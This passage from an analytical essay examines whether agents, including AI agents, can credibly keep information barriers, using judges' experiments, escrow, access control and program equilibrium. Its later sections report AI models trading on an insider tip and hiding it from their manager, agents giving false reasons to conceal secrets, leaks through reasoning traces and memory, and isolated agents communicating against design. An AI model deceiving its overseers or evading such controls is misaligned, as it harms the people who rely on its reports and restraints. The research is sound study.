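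Soto replied that these designs are all equivalent and that the problem recurs in whatever decides what the sandbox may return. The workshop example supports him if the agent is an ordinary maximiser. "Offer 40" is both true and useful advice, so a sandbox that shares the agent's goals will return it.

The commenter also argued that information should never hurt an agent, because the agent can still do what it would have done without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, made the related objection in the same discussion that an updateless agent has no need to stay ignorant, because it responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn freely, but said it must still choose in advance which discoveries its actions will depend on, and that no rule for making that choice is right for every set of beliefs. An agent with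 mistaken beliefs may choose badly, and two agents with different beliefs may choose policies that conflict.

Another participant suggested dividing information by type. An agent would let its actions depend on the results of its own calculations but treat its observations updatelessly. This is a fixed rule, like sorting the owner's papers by sender, and has the same kind of drawback. Soto doubted that the two types can be cleanly separated and that every other agent would respect the division. The participant accepted that the rule would sometimes lose some value.

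Soto also conceded that the problem might be solvable in particular cases. He thought it insoluble only in full generality, that is, for every set of beliefs an agent might start with. Many barriers are particular cases. The agent buying the workshop, for example, knows what the secret is, who could misuse it and what an uninformed negotiator would offer, so it can write a tolerable rule before any papers arrive. An agent that deals with all kinds of secrets in unforeseen situations is much closer to the general case that Soto thought insoluble.

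### Freud's censor

Jean-Paul Sartre had made a similar argument about the human mind. Freud had proposed that people hide painful truths from themselves through a censor that keeps certain wishes and memories out of consciousness. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre objected that the censor must know the truth in order to keep it hidden, because it has to tell the impulses it stops from those it lets through. Patients also often become evasive or break off treatment when a psychoanalyst gets close to the truth, which suggests that something in them recognises how close the analyst has come. Sartre concluded that Freud had only moved self-deception into the censor without explaining it.

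An agent's gatekeeper is in a less paradoxical position than a self-deceiver, who seems to have to both know something and not know it. Part of the workshop's buyer can know the reserve price, as long as the negotiator's offer doesn't depend on that knowledge. Sartre's argument therefore doesn't rule out an internal barrier, but it shows that dividing the agent leaves one part that knows the secret and still has to be trustworthy.

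The philosopher Donald Davidson described how a mind can be divided without a part that runs the barrier. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) and *Deception and Division* (1986), he argued that a person can hold two conflicting beliefs without ever putting them together. One of his examples is Carlos, who has good reason to think he will fail his driving test. The thought is so unpleasant that it leads him to believe he will pass, but its unpleasantness is no evidence that he will. For Davidson, a mind is divided wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it, so no part has to inspect what crosses the boundary.

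A useful barrier would be hard to build this way, though. Carlos's mind divided where it did because of what he feared, whereas the agent needs a division that stops the bank's letter and lets the guarantee through. Davidson also regarded such divisions as failures of rationality. Carlos violates the principle of total evidence, which says that one should believe what all one's evidence supports. An agent that reasons well would put the two beliefs together, and the division would disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

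### Judges who had to hear what they excluded

Judges routinely do the gatekeeper's job. When one side objects to evidence, the judge often has to look at it to decide whether the law allows it. In a trial without a jury, the same judge then decides the case and must disregard anything she has excluded.

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), by federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich and law professors Guthrie and Rachlinski, reports experiments with 265 judges at five training conferences. Each judge ruled on several short invented cases. Some judges got a version of a case that contained inadmissible information and others got the same case without it, so a difference between their rulings could be attributed to the information.

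In the case most like the gatekeeper's, a consultant says that a film studio promised him a producer's credit. Some of the judges had to rule on whether the studio could use a taped conversation in which the consultant admits to his lawyer that he never asked for the credit. Among the judges who knew nothing of the tape, 25 of 45 found for the consultant, compared with only 7 of the 24 who read the conversation and ruled it privileged.

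| Information to be disregarded | Judges who never learned it | Judges who learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant's taped talk with his lawyer | 25 of 45 found for him | 7 of 24 |
| Accuser's sexual history in a rape case | 27 of 55 convicted | 7 of 35 |
| Injured man's earlier demand for $10 million | Average award $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Injured man's earlier demand for $175,000 | Average award $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
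| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use in sentencing | 78 months in prison (12 of 13 judges) | 85.9 months on average |
| What the police found in a search, when judging if they had good enough grounds for it | 11 of 46 said yes | 13 of 47 |

In the rows on the tape, the sexual history and the sentencing, the right-hand column counts only judges who had refused to admit the information. These judges might have differed from their colleagues in other ways. But among everyone who read the taped conversation, including the twelve who admitted it as evidence, 10 of 36 found for the consultant, which is just as far from 25 of 45.

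The cases were short and hypothetical. A judge in a real trial would have much more evidence to weigh and more at stake. Some participants seem to have recognised the danger. One drew an extra box on the questionnaire, labelled it "recuse self" and ticked it.

The judges did disregard some things. Knowing what a search had turned up made no clear difference to whether they thought it justified, though the experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. They also ignored a confession that the police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich tested searches again in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), with more than 900 judges, and again found that those who knew the outcome ruled similarly to those who didn't. This may be because the law on searches directs judges to the facts the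 officer had at the time, which works rather like a fixed rule.

Jurors have similar difficulties. Steblay and colleagues (2006) pooled 48 experiments in which people acting as jurors heard inadmissible evidence. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the evidence still had a small but robust effect on verdicts after a judge had told jurors to disregard it.

Wistrich and colleagues review several psychological explanations, one of which is close to Sartre's point about the censor. To suppress a thought, a person has to check that he isn't thinking it, which requires keeping the thought available for comparison. In one experiment, students told not to think of a white bear thought of one more than once a minute. Information also changes how people interpret other things they learn, often without their noticing, so setting aside the original fact does not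 undo its effects.

How well people can ignore something also depends on why they are asked to. In one experiment on a murder trial, 24% of participants convicted when they heard nothing about an incriminating phone call, and 79% did when the judge admitted a recording of it. When the judge excluded the recording because the police had made it illegally, 55% convicted. When he excluded it because it was too faint to make out, 24% did. Participants seemed able to disregard the recording when they had reason to think it worthless, but many did not when they still believed it. A gatekeeper also believes the secrets it has to ignore, since the bank's letter is accurate and everyone knows it.

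None of this need apply to an agent that can delete a fact from its memory or make its decision with a copy of itself that never had the fact. Such an agent could find out what it would have done without the fact and do that. People mostly cannot, so they separate the gatekeeper from the person who decides. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that a judge who supervises settlement talks not decide the same case, and they prefer jury trials partly because a judge can keep information from jurors but not from herself. Kornhauser explains double-blind drug trials in the same way. The experimenter could ask doctors to ignore which patients got the real drug, but conscious attempts to ignore information do not fully work, so the experimenter keeps it from them.

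### What a missing page gives away

Withholding information from a decision maker does not stop every leak, because the decision maker can infer something from its absence. American judges tell a jury to draw no conclusion from a defendant's decision not to testify, because jurors might take his silence as a sign of guilt. The commenter who proposed cognitive sandboxes saw the same danger, and so wanted the agent not to ask why a sandbox had returned nothing.

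The size of such a leak is easy to calculate in the workshop example. Setting the guarantee aside, suppose the gatekeeper now removes every letter that reveals the reserve price and does nothing else. The owner's papers have numbered pages, so the negotiator can see when one is missing. Banks write more often to people who owe them a lot, so suppose there is a letter to remove 80% of the time when the reserve price is 70 and 20% of the time when it is 40.

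If a page is missing, the reserve price is 70 with probability 0.8, and the negotiator offers 70 as before, for a gain of 40. If no page is missing, the reserve price is 40 with probability 0.8. An offer of 40 is then worth 0.8 × 70 = 56, so the negotiator makes that offer instead. Each case comes up half the time, so the agent's average gain rises from 40 to 48. Reading the letters would have raised it to 55, so the page numbers alone provide more than half of the secret's value. The owner's average gain falls from 15 to 3.

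The gatekeeper could prevent this by renumbering the pages or by always sending the same number. Either way, it has to follow the same fixed rule whether or not it has something to hide, and accept that rule's drawbacks.

Outsiders can also try to infer what an agent knows from what it does. If the negotiator usually offers 70 and suddenly offers 40 to an owner who can only just afford to accept it, the owner may suspect that someone has read his letter. He can't be sure, because an honest negotiator might have made the same offer for other reasons. The agent may therefore lose trust even if its barrier held, and it can deny a real leak by calling the offer a coincidence.

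### A leak is not a decision

These leaks can happen even when no one wants the barrier to fail. The judges had excluded the evidence themselves and presumably meant to keep to their rulings, and the scrupulous gatekeeper removed every letter it should have. An agent with unified goals may be eager to stop such leaks, because they make people like the owner trust it less, whether or not it chose to benefit from them. It can improve its rules, renumber its pages and keep its negotiator away from the files, but it could still take the barrier down on purpose.

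A gatekeeper that reads everything makes deliberate removal more attractive, because it knows exactly when removing the barrier would be worthwhile. In the payoff model, the agent left its own barrier up when the gain from removing it was 20 or less. Suppose 99 secrets in 100 are worth 5 to the agent and the other is worth 1,000. An agent that can't tell them apart expects to gain 14.95 from using a secret, which is below 20, so it always leaves the barrier up and even the most valuable secret is safe. If its gatekeeper has read them all, the agent leaves the barrier up for the 99 and takes it down for the one worth 1,000. The boss in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model benefited from ignorance in the same way.

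The agent could therefore make its barrier safer by using a gatekeeper that sorts sealed envelopes by the sender's name and never opens them, but the agent could still open them whenever it liked. On these figures, having the gatekeeper look inside is worth an average of 9.8 per secret, provided nobody outside finds out. The gatekeeper's ignorance is then another barrier that the agent has to enforce on itself, and it has the same kind of reason to remove it.

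## What could make others believe that the barrier will hold?

A gatekeeper that sorts sealed envelopes would reassure people more if the agent had no way of opening the envelopes. The agent could arrange that by leaving them with someone else, and there are other ways to make a barrier more believable. In the payoff model, an agent keeps its barrier as long as

$$g \leq d(F+V)$$

where $g$ is its gain from a breach, $d$ the chance that others find out, $F$ the penalty an outside party then imposes, and $V$ the value to the agent of being trusted in future. A remedy has to lower $g$ or raise one of the other terms, and outsiders have to be able to see that it does.

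### Escrow and access rights

In an escrow arrangement, an outside party keeps something valuable and releases it only on agreed terms. The buyer who fears her own forgiveness could have the reports on failed jobs sent straight to an independent engineering firm, which would correct her drawings and return them without showing her the reports. She could no longer read a report just by deciding to, so the barrier would be outside-held and her $g$ would be zero as long as the firm refused her.

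An agent that has left a secret with an outside holder could still offer to pay the holder to hand it over. Suppose the secret is worth 1,000 to the agent, the chance of discovery is 0.2, and the agent would lose trust worth 100 if discovered. Its expected loss is 20, so it can offer the holder up to 980. The holder does better to refuse if it would lose more than 4,900 on discovery, because 0.2 × 4,900 = 980. Without a holder, outsiders' trust would have to be worth more than 5,000 to the agent itself to deter it. The holder in effect adds its own $F$ and $V$ to the agent's, so the total that must be at stake is the same, but a holder that keeps secrets for hundreds of other clients may already have that much to lose.

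Computer security specialists distinguish two ways of controlling who can read a file. Under discretionary access control, the file's owner decides. According to NIST, the American standards institute, such a policy can let anyone with access pass the contents on or change the rules. Under mandatory access control, one policy applies to all users and they cannot change it. In NIST's example of military secrets, the owner of a top-secret document cannot decide who has top-secret clearance or reclassify the document as secret.

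An agent could impose mandatory access control on its own modules, so that its sales module cannot open the records module's files. But somebody has to administer the system, and if the agent has the administrator's password, the controls are mandatory for each module but discretionary for the agent as a whole. The part with the password has the same goals as the sales module, so it will change the rules whenever the agent would gain by it.

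The mechanism that checks access requests must therefore be out of the agent's reach. Security engineers call their requirements for such a mechanism a reference monitor. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a web page that reproduces one of NIST's security controls, lists three: the mechanism must be tamperproof, check every request, and be small enough for people to be sure they have analysed and tested all of it. NIST's *general reference monitor concept* applies the idea to any mechanism that enforces a constraint, which would include an information barrier.

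A self-held barrier is not tamperproof, because the agent it restrains can alter it. The other requirements are hard to meet even with an outside administrator. The negotiator who noticed a missing page in the workshop owner's papers learned something without making a request that a gatekeeper could refuse. A gatekeeper that judges documents by their meaning is too complicated to test completely, while a rule that sorts them by sender is easy to test but misclassifies more of them.

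### A different owner

A custodian doesn't help when the part of an organisation that holds other people's secrets also has to use those secrets. The organisation may then have to give up that whole part.

In the late 1990s General Motors (GM) owned Delphi, which made car parts. Other carmakers would have had to show Delphi their designs to buy from it. Press reports from 1998 and 1999 describe them as reluctant to do so because they feared Delphi would share what it learned with GM. Fadeev and Powell say in *A Theory of Firm Boundaries and Knowledge Sharing* (2026) that this reluctance prompted GM to spin Delphi off as an independent company.

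Their model explains when a firm has to go that far. A firm that learns something about a rival's secret can misuse it, but loses by trying if it has got the secret wrong. Let $b$ be the gain from a correct guess, $c$ the loss from a wrong one, and $p$ the probability that the guess is correct. Misuse does not pay as long as

$$p\,b \leq (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \leq \frac{c}{b+c}$$

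Fadeev and Powell call this upper limit on $p$ the safety threshold. The rival can safely reveal its secret up to that precision. But if it reveals only part of the secret, the work it needs done is more likely to fail, because whoever does the work is partly guessing too.

Suppose, for illustration, that anyone who guesses wrong loses 9, while a correct guess gains a competing carmaker 6 and an independent parts maker 1. The safety threshold is then 0.6 for the carmaker and 0.9 for the parts maker. Suppose also that whoever owns the parts factory has to make decisions about both carmakers' products, and so needs to know about both designs.

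| Owner of the factory | Chance that GM's project succeeds | Chance that the rival's project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| GM | 100% | 60% |
| Independent supplier | 90% | 90% |
| Rival | 60% | 100% |

GM's own project does slightly worse with an independent supplier, because a supplier with its own factory can misuse GM's secrets too. On these figures, total value is highest with an independent supplier as long as neither project is worth more than three times the other. If GM's project is worth more than three times the rival's, GM should keep the factory and accept that the rival will hold something back.

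The answer changes if the rival's product does not depend on any decision by the factory's owner. GM can then keep the supplier as a subsidiary. The subsidiary learns the rival's whole secret, GM learns none of it, and both projects are certain to succeed. Fadeev and Powell compare this to an internal Chinese wall. But in their model a mediator controls what each party learns, and they leave open how a real firm would stop a subsidiary from telling its parent. They identify cases where a barrier could replace a spin-off, but they give no reason for the rival to believe that the barrier will hold.

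A spin-off mainly lowers $g$, because an independent Delphi no longer works for GM's shareholders. It also raises $V$, because Delphi gains customers it could lose. GM cannot remove the new barrier on its own, but Delphi can, and GM might offer to buy what Delphi knows. The rivals are again relying on a firm to restrain itself, though Delphi has less reason to breach the barrier than GM did.

The spin-off helped because it changed whose interests Delphi served. A software agent could similarly transfer one of its modules to another company, but if the module kept the agent's goals, it would keep passing secrets back without being paid to, unless its new owner prevented it.

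### Erasing the information

People cannot forget a secret on request, but a computer system might be able to. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives this as a reason to build AI agents that forget. In one of its examples, a medical system looks for suitable blood donors, who would hesitate to tell it their HIV status. In another, an inventor must reveal an idea to an investor to get funding and risks losing the idea to them, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962.

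*Conditional Recall* (2025) solves Arrow's problem in a thought experiment about selling a list of names to the KGB. The KGB won't pay until it has checked the names, and has no reason to pay afterwards. In the solution, the buyers pay and then read the list. If they don't like it, they take a pill that makes them forget it, and they get their money back. The deal still needs an intermediary to return the money once they have taken the pill, and the buyers keep the seller in custody until the matter is settled.

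Erasing the information reduces $g$ to zero, since an agent cannot profit from information it no longer has, and removes the need for a barrier. Until then, however, only the agent enforces its promise to erase, and an agent that expects to profit from the information would rather keep a copy when the time comes. Erasing its records could also lower $d$ for past misuse, because the records may be the only evidence of it.

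Outsiders would therefore want proof that no copy remains. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) shows that an AI agent may hold information in its model's parameters, stored conversations, summaries, user profiles, cached observations and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Deleting the original record leaves all of these in place, so the proof would have to cover them too. The agent may also be able to look the information up again with an outside tool.

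Questioning an agent cannot prove that it has forgotten a fact. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) describes a benchmark that asks a system the same question after two versions of a conversation, only one of which includes a request to forget the answer. The system should answer correctly after the ordinary version and report that the information is unavailable after the other. Comparing the two distinguishes a system that forgot the fact from one that never stored it. Further questions test whether the fact can be extracted in other ways, such as by telling the system to disregard any earlier request to delete it. These tests are useful for finding accidental failures, but an agent that was hiding the fact could give the same answers as one that had lost it.

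Controlling the agent's surroundings from the start would be more convincing. A client could run a fresh copy of the agent on his own computer, with no network connection. He would show it the secret, let it return one short answer, and then wipe the machine. Only the answer would have left the machine, so he would not need to search for copies elsewhere. But the client would then be doing the erasing instead of the agent.

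Unlike a barrier, erasure also prevents anyone from using the information. If the medical system deletes a donor's history, doctors cannot consult it when a patient later falls ill from the blood. The forgiving buyer could try to save her engineers' lessons by letting them read a report, correct their drawings and destroy the report before the renewals desk decides. But the corrected drawings would preserve part of the report. If the engineers have just redesigned a bolt, the renewals desk can guess that the bolt caused the failure and that the supplier was not to blame.

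### Letting others read the program

An agent could instead keep the information and let others check how it will use it. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) provides the standard model of this. Two programmers each decide whether to let the public use their disk space. Each would most like the other to share while he refuses, but both would rather both share than both refuse. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If they play it once in the ordinary way, both refuse, because refusing is better for each whatever the other does.

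Tennenholtz supposes that each programmer submits a program to decide for him, and that each program can read the other's text. One such program shares if the other program is identical to itself and refuses otherwise. If both programmers submit it, both share. If one submits anything else, the other's program refuses, and the one who switched gets at most what he would get if both refused. Neither therefore has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. He also proved that, in other games, programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as he could secure if all the others were punishing him.

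A client could likewise confide in an agent only if its program never opens the barrier. Checking the program first would do more than raise $d$, since even certain discovery afterwards does not deter a breach that is valuable enough. If the client can see beforehand that the program would breach the barrier, he keeps his secret to himself, so the agent has nothing to gain by being untrustworthy, however valuable the secret is.

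But the program must not change after the client has read it. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs the programs as submitted, and he remarks that this computer can be viewed as a mediator. An agent that controls its own computer could show the client an honest program, learn the secret and then rewrite the program. A barrier that depends on inspection is therefore outside-held if someone else keeps the program unchanged, and self-held otherwise.

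Comparing texts is also a crude test, since a harmless difference in wording makes it fail. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe programs that look for proofs instead. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") cooperates only if it can find a proof, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if the limit is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. A client's program could similarly look for a proof that the agent's program leaves the barrier up, without requiring any particular text.

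Clients rarely get to read everything. Duclaux and colleagues point out that outsiders may only be able to question an AI system, or may know little more than which company made it. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs that learned more about each other could sustain more cooperation, which suggests that even partial inspection has some value. But reading code doesn't protect someone who misunderstands it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs for games of this kind and found both deceptive and cooperative strategies.

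There are considerable doubts about whether Tennenholtz's approach is practical, because it suits compact programs that another agent can understand by reading them. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of ways AI systems might make believable promises to one another, Leskelä notes that advances in AI have come mostly from training systems in large environments, and that the resulting systems may remain as opaque to each other as human brains are.

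Dividing a system into modules might help, since each module would be smaller and easier to examine. But Leskelä doubts that the parts of a capable agent could be separate enough to prevent it from using trustworthy modules in underhand ways. This objection applies to compartmentalization in general. An inspector might find nothing wrong with the records module or the sales module and still miss a way for information to pass between them. The agent might also have altered its surroundings before the inspection, for instance by leaving a copy of the secret on another machine.

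Leskelä considers several ways around these problems:

- Agents could jointly build a much more powerful system to judge whether each of them is honest. It would be expensive, and might still fail. Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and still mostly cannot explain its behaviour.
- An agent could use a simple automatic device that others can understand. Such a device cannot express complicated promises, and it may go off by mistake when something unexpected happens.
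- An agent could appoint a delegate with different goals. Others would then have to verify the delegate, which may be just as opaque, unless they can watch someone train it for that one task.

A later research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, mentions a similar delegate, a subagent that must follow instructions others can audit. It also describes a danger when checking takes time. Two AI systems could each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either had seen what the other did. The buyer has a milder form of this problem, because locking her reports away doesn't help with her current job if the supplier decides to slack before he can check the lock.

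Inspection can also reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong. If it lets the other side's inspectors in, they will also discover the army's weak point. Similarly, an inspector who examines how an agent protects one client's secret might see the secrets of all the others. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that discloses private information only to a program that has made the matching commitment. They acknowledge that current systems are not capable of this kind of transparency.

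### Reputation

Reputation can make the barrier credible without a custodian, new owner or inspector. The agent still controls the barrier but leaves it up because it wants people to trust it later, so the barrier's credibility depends entirely on $d$ and $V$.

Reputation protects small secrets better than large ones, because $V$ does not rise with the value of the secret. The protection also weakens as the agent runs out of future business. Suppose that the chance of discovery is 0.2 and each future client is worth 10 to the agent. With ten clients still to come, the barrier withstands a gain of 20 from breaching it. With three to come, it withstands a gain of 6, and with the last client it withstands no gain. If everybody knows who the last client will be, the loss of trust can spread back to earlier clients, as it did with the buyer and her suppliers.

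Leskelä points out that rising stakes make matters worse. Most agents, including those that would cheat later, would rather be honest while the stakes are low, so their early honesty provides little information. In a contest where the winner can eliminate its rivals, higher stakes also mean fewer dealings afterwards. An agent that passes up a gain of 5 on each of fifty small secrets gives up 250, but it comes out ahead if its clean record then persuades someone to entrust it with a secret worth 1,000 that it can exploit.

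The threat of losing trust deters breaches only if people also hear about them. If an agent would lose trust worth 100 when caught, a 0.2 chance of discovery makes its expected loss 20, which deters it from using a secret to gain less than that. If the chance falls to 0.01, the expected loss is only 1. The agent can lower the chance of discovery by using a secret only for decisions it could plausibly have made without it. Even a client who discovers a breach may say nothing, because complaining in public could expose the secret to everyone else.

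Others can strengthen an agent's reputation by vouching for it. Leskelä imagines three agents, A, B and C. A and B trust each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because they share a history. A and C can then make agreements through B. An agent could also leave a deposit with a third party, which would raise $F$ because the agent would forfeit the deposit if somebody proved a breach. Both arrangements again rely on an outsider.

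### How much trust is enough?

Escrow, a change of ownership and reliable inspection all depend on an outsider. Erasure destroys the information and usually needs an outsider to confirm it. Reputation works without an outsider or erasure, but it protects secrets only up to a limit.

A defender of self-held barriers can reply that partial credibility is often enough. A client whose secret is worth 15 to the agent can rely on a barrier that withstands 20, and the supplier works as long as he thinks a pardon is unlikely enough. People can also adjust how much they reveal. In Fadeev and Powell's model, the rival reveals its design to GM only up to the safety threshold, and in the example its project still succeeds six times in ten with GM in charge of the factory. Fadeev and Powell add that sharing more and tolerating some misuse can be best if the misuse would be harmful but not disastrous.

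A company planning a huge takeover could similarly ask the agent for advice about an industry without naming its target. Suppose that this general advice is worth 6 to the company and specific advice 10, and that the vaguer information is worth 15 to the agent, while the target's name is worth 1,000. The barrier withstands a gain of 15, so the company gets 6 where it would otherwise have stayed away. It still misses the other 4 because it cannot trust the barrier with the target's name, so it would pay at most 4 for an outside holder that it could trust. Withholding details would not work with a password, which is no use to anyone unless it is complete.

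## Do today's AI agents keep barriers that depend on their own restraint?

People already trust AI agents with secrets. An assistant built on a language model (a program trained to produce text, such as GPT or Claude) may read its user's email and calendar and write to strangers on the user's behalf. Whoever sets it up can either show the model a secret and instruct it not to reveal it, or design the software so that the model never receives the secret.

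A barrier that consists only of an instruction to the model depends almost entirely on the model's own restraint, because the model has the secret and decides what to write next. If software instead limits what the model can access, the barrier is enforced from outside the model, as long as the model cannot change that software.

### A trading agent with a tip

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a simulation where it played an investment manager. It received a tip about a coming merger and a warning that management would be unhappy to discover anyone acting on it. GPT-4 made the trade and then left the tip out of its report to its manager (recounted in Shkolnikov 2026, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*). Its prompt contained no instruction to lie.

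Aithos, a group that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, later ran the scenario on seven models newer than GPT-4 for *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*. It used the original text and 36 variations that kept the dilemma the same, with 300 runs of each. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused the illegal trade every time. The DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models often made the trade, and for three of these four, superficial changes to the text raised the rate from zero to between 70% and 88% of runs.

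Llama 3.3 traded on the tip in 88% of runs when its employer was called Phoenix Asset Management and in 43% when it was called Meridian Partners. A company's name does not affect the gain from the trade, the chance of discovery or the penalty, so the payoff model cannot explain the difference.

The consistent refusals are encouraging, but the scenario had been public for some time. The four models that made the trade did so more often with the published text than, on average, with the variations. Aithos suggests that they may have learned to imitate the behaviour described in the original paper. If a model can learn from published text to make this trade, another model might also learn to refuse this trade in particular.

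### Telling a model to keep a secret

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) tested a more ordinary conflict in *Trilemma*. Four employees of a simulated company have their AI agents divide up some work. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have each told colleagues in private messages that they avoid Bob because he has harassed them, but one of the two has to work with him. Their agents can read these messages, and the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking anyone who refuses a job what the real obstacle is.

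Seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, each went through this ten times at three levels of instruction. When the prompt did not mention confidentiality, 71% of Alice's and Carol's agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. The share fell to 29% with an instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters, and to 1% with a stronger, more specific instruction.

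A firm instruction can therefore stop a model from stating a secret, but the model may still act on the secret. Of the 140 agents with the middle instruction, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of them defended this with false or misleading reasons, such as that she was better suited to the other job. Most runs ended without a valid division of the work. Both women's agents refused only the job that involved Bob, so he could also have learned something from their conduct, much as the workshop owner could from a suspiciously low offer.

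Models also have to recognise what is private when nobody has listed it for them. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 936 tasks involving email, documents and other everyday applications. No task required the agents to disclose the private details they came across, but the wording encouraged oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leaked private details in 32.5% of tasks, the lowest rate, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 94.4%. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager on a candidate, and the agent included a sensitive background check.

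The agents protected obvious secrets better than subtle ones. On average, they leaked credit card information 17% of the time and personal preferences 85% of the time. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues chose wording that tends to cause leaks. *CI-Work* (2026) tested nine mostly older models on workplace tasks that mixed information the agent needed with information it should have withheld. The share of cases with violations ranged from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 51% for Grok-3.

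### Secrets in the working notes

Many models write a reasoning trace, a set of working notes, before they answer. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) gave models a prompt containing a story and a password. The prompt instructed the model to tell the story only to someone who gave the password, and never to reveal the password itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed either to people who had not given the password, but the password often appeared in the summaries of its reasoning that developers can see.

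Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at such notes, called reasoning traces, in *Leaky Thoughts*. They invented 20 people with 26 personal details each and asked models whether to share a given detail in situations such as booking a restaurant table. The prompt told the models to use placeholders such as "<name>" in their traces instead of the real details. Seven of the eight reasoning models followed this instruction in about 1% of their traces or less, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it in 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained real details.

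Green and colleagues then read 100 traces with leaks. About three quarters of the leaks were recollection, where a model considering whether to reveal someone's age began by writing down the age. Green and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a pink elephant, which is also how Wistrich and colleagues explained part of the judges' difficulty with inadmissible evidence. The details in the traces seem to help the models, because replacing them with placeholders before the model answered made its answers slightly more discreet but considerably less useful.

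Making the models reason for longer led them to disclose less in their answers but put more private details in their notes. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports a similar pattern for four models on 1,000 cases in which an agent could combine separate pieces of information into a sensitive conclusion. Turning on reasoning reduced the leak rate in the final answer from 89% to 81%, but some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the reasoning trace.

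A secret that an agent writes into its reasoning or memory can leak later. Green and colleagues found that the models' reasoning leaked into their answers 5.6% of the time. *AgentTell* (2026) studied web-browsing agents that keep a memory. The agents recorded a secret in memory in 93% of sessions when the task required using it, and in 26% when it did not. Once in memory, the secret leaked more than 80% of the time in both cases. The agents were therefore worst at protecting secrets they had a legitimate reason to use, and those are the secrets for which a barrier has an advantage over deletion.

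### Keeping the information out of reach

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system whose barriers come from limits on what its agents can access. An agent called the Composer drafts a document from source material, and a second, the Corroborator, checks the claims against the sources. A third, the Critic, has no function for opening the sources, so it judges whether the draft makes sense on its own, without being swayed by knowing that good evidence exists.

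In 474 writing projects, the Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and classed 381 of them, or 52%, as fabricated, meaning that the sources did not support at least one claim. In one project, the Composer had to summarize a literature review but had only a list of search results. It first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. On its fourth attempt, the Composer refused to make anything up and suggested alternatives.

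A Corroborator that tossed a coin would also have accepted about half the documents, so the nearly even split alone doesn't establish the quality control that Waites sees in it. No panel of experts checked the Corroborator's verdicts. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, and Waites ran no controlled comparison with a system without the barriers. The 52% figure also measures the quality of the drafts rather than the strength of the barrier around the Critic, which had no particular reason to seek the sources.

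Some information about the sources could still have reached the Critic. It sees a draft only after the Corroborator has approved it, so a Critic that knew the procedure could infer that the evidence was sound. The workshop negotiator inferred the owner's reserve price from the page numbers in a similar way. The Critic also has a function for listing feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports.

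Waites argues that such barriers are better than a bank's because nobody can violate them. A banker can break a rule, but an agent without the function for opening a file cannot open it, whatever its instructions or incentives. His claim depends on a qualification he makes at one point, "short of system modification". An agent with a few fixed functions for handling documents may have no way to modify the system, but many agents now write and run their own code. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated on a large scale, according to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

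Even if no agent tampers with the software, it can be hard to tell whether information has crossed the barrier. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one agent is allowed to read the files on a confidential deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A system that checks these actions separately will approve both. A breach occurs only if something from the files influences a message. To detect that, the records would have to show what each message was derived from, which is difficult if the information passes through a model along the way.

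### Does one model have one set of goals?

The argument against self-held barriers assumes that the agent has unified goals. In *Trilemma*, one model played every agent in a run, yet Alice's and Carol's agents competed for the same job, and usually neither gave in, because each pursued the aims of the person it represented. Copies of a model therefore do not necessarily share goals, and a conflict between users might give some support to a barrier between the copies that serve them. Copies working for the same user on the same task are much more likely to share goals.

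Within a single run, an agent can pursue an aim quite steadily, as the 135 agents that kept trying to avoid Bob did. Guo and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence about consistency between runs. They repeated each task five times and found that the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by between 4 and 19 percentage points, depending on the agent. Suppose that the best agent had simply had a 32.5% chance of leaking on every attempt at every task. The share with at least one leak would then have risen to

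$$1-(1-0.325)^5 \approx 0.86$$

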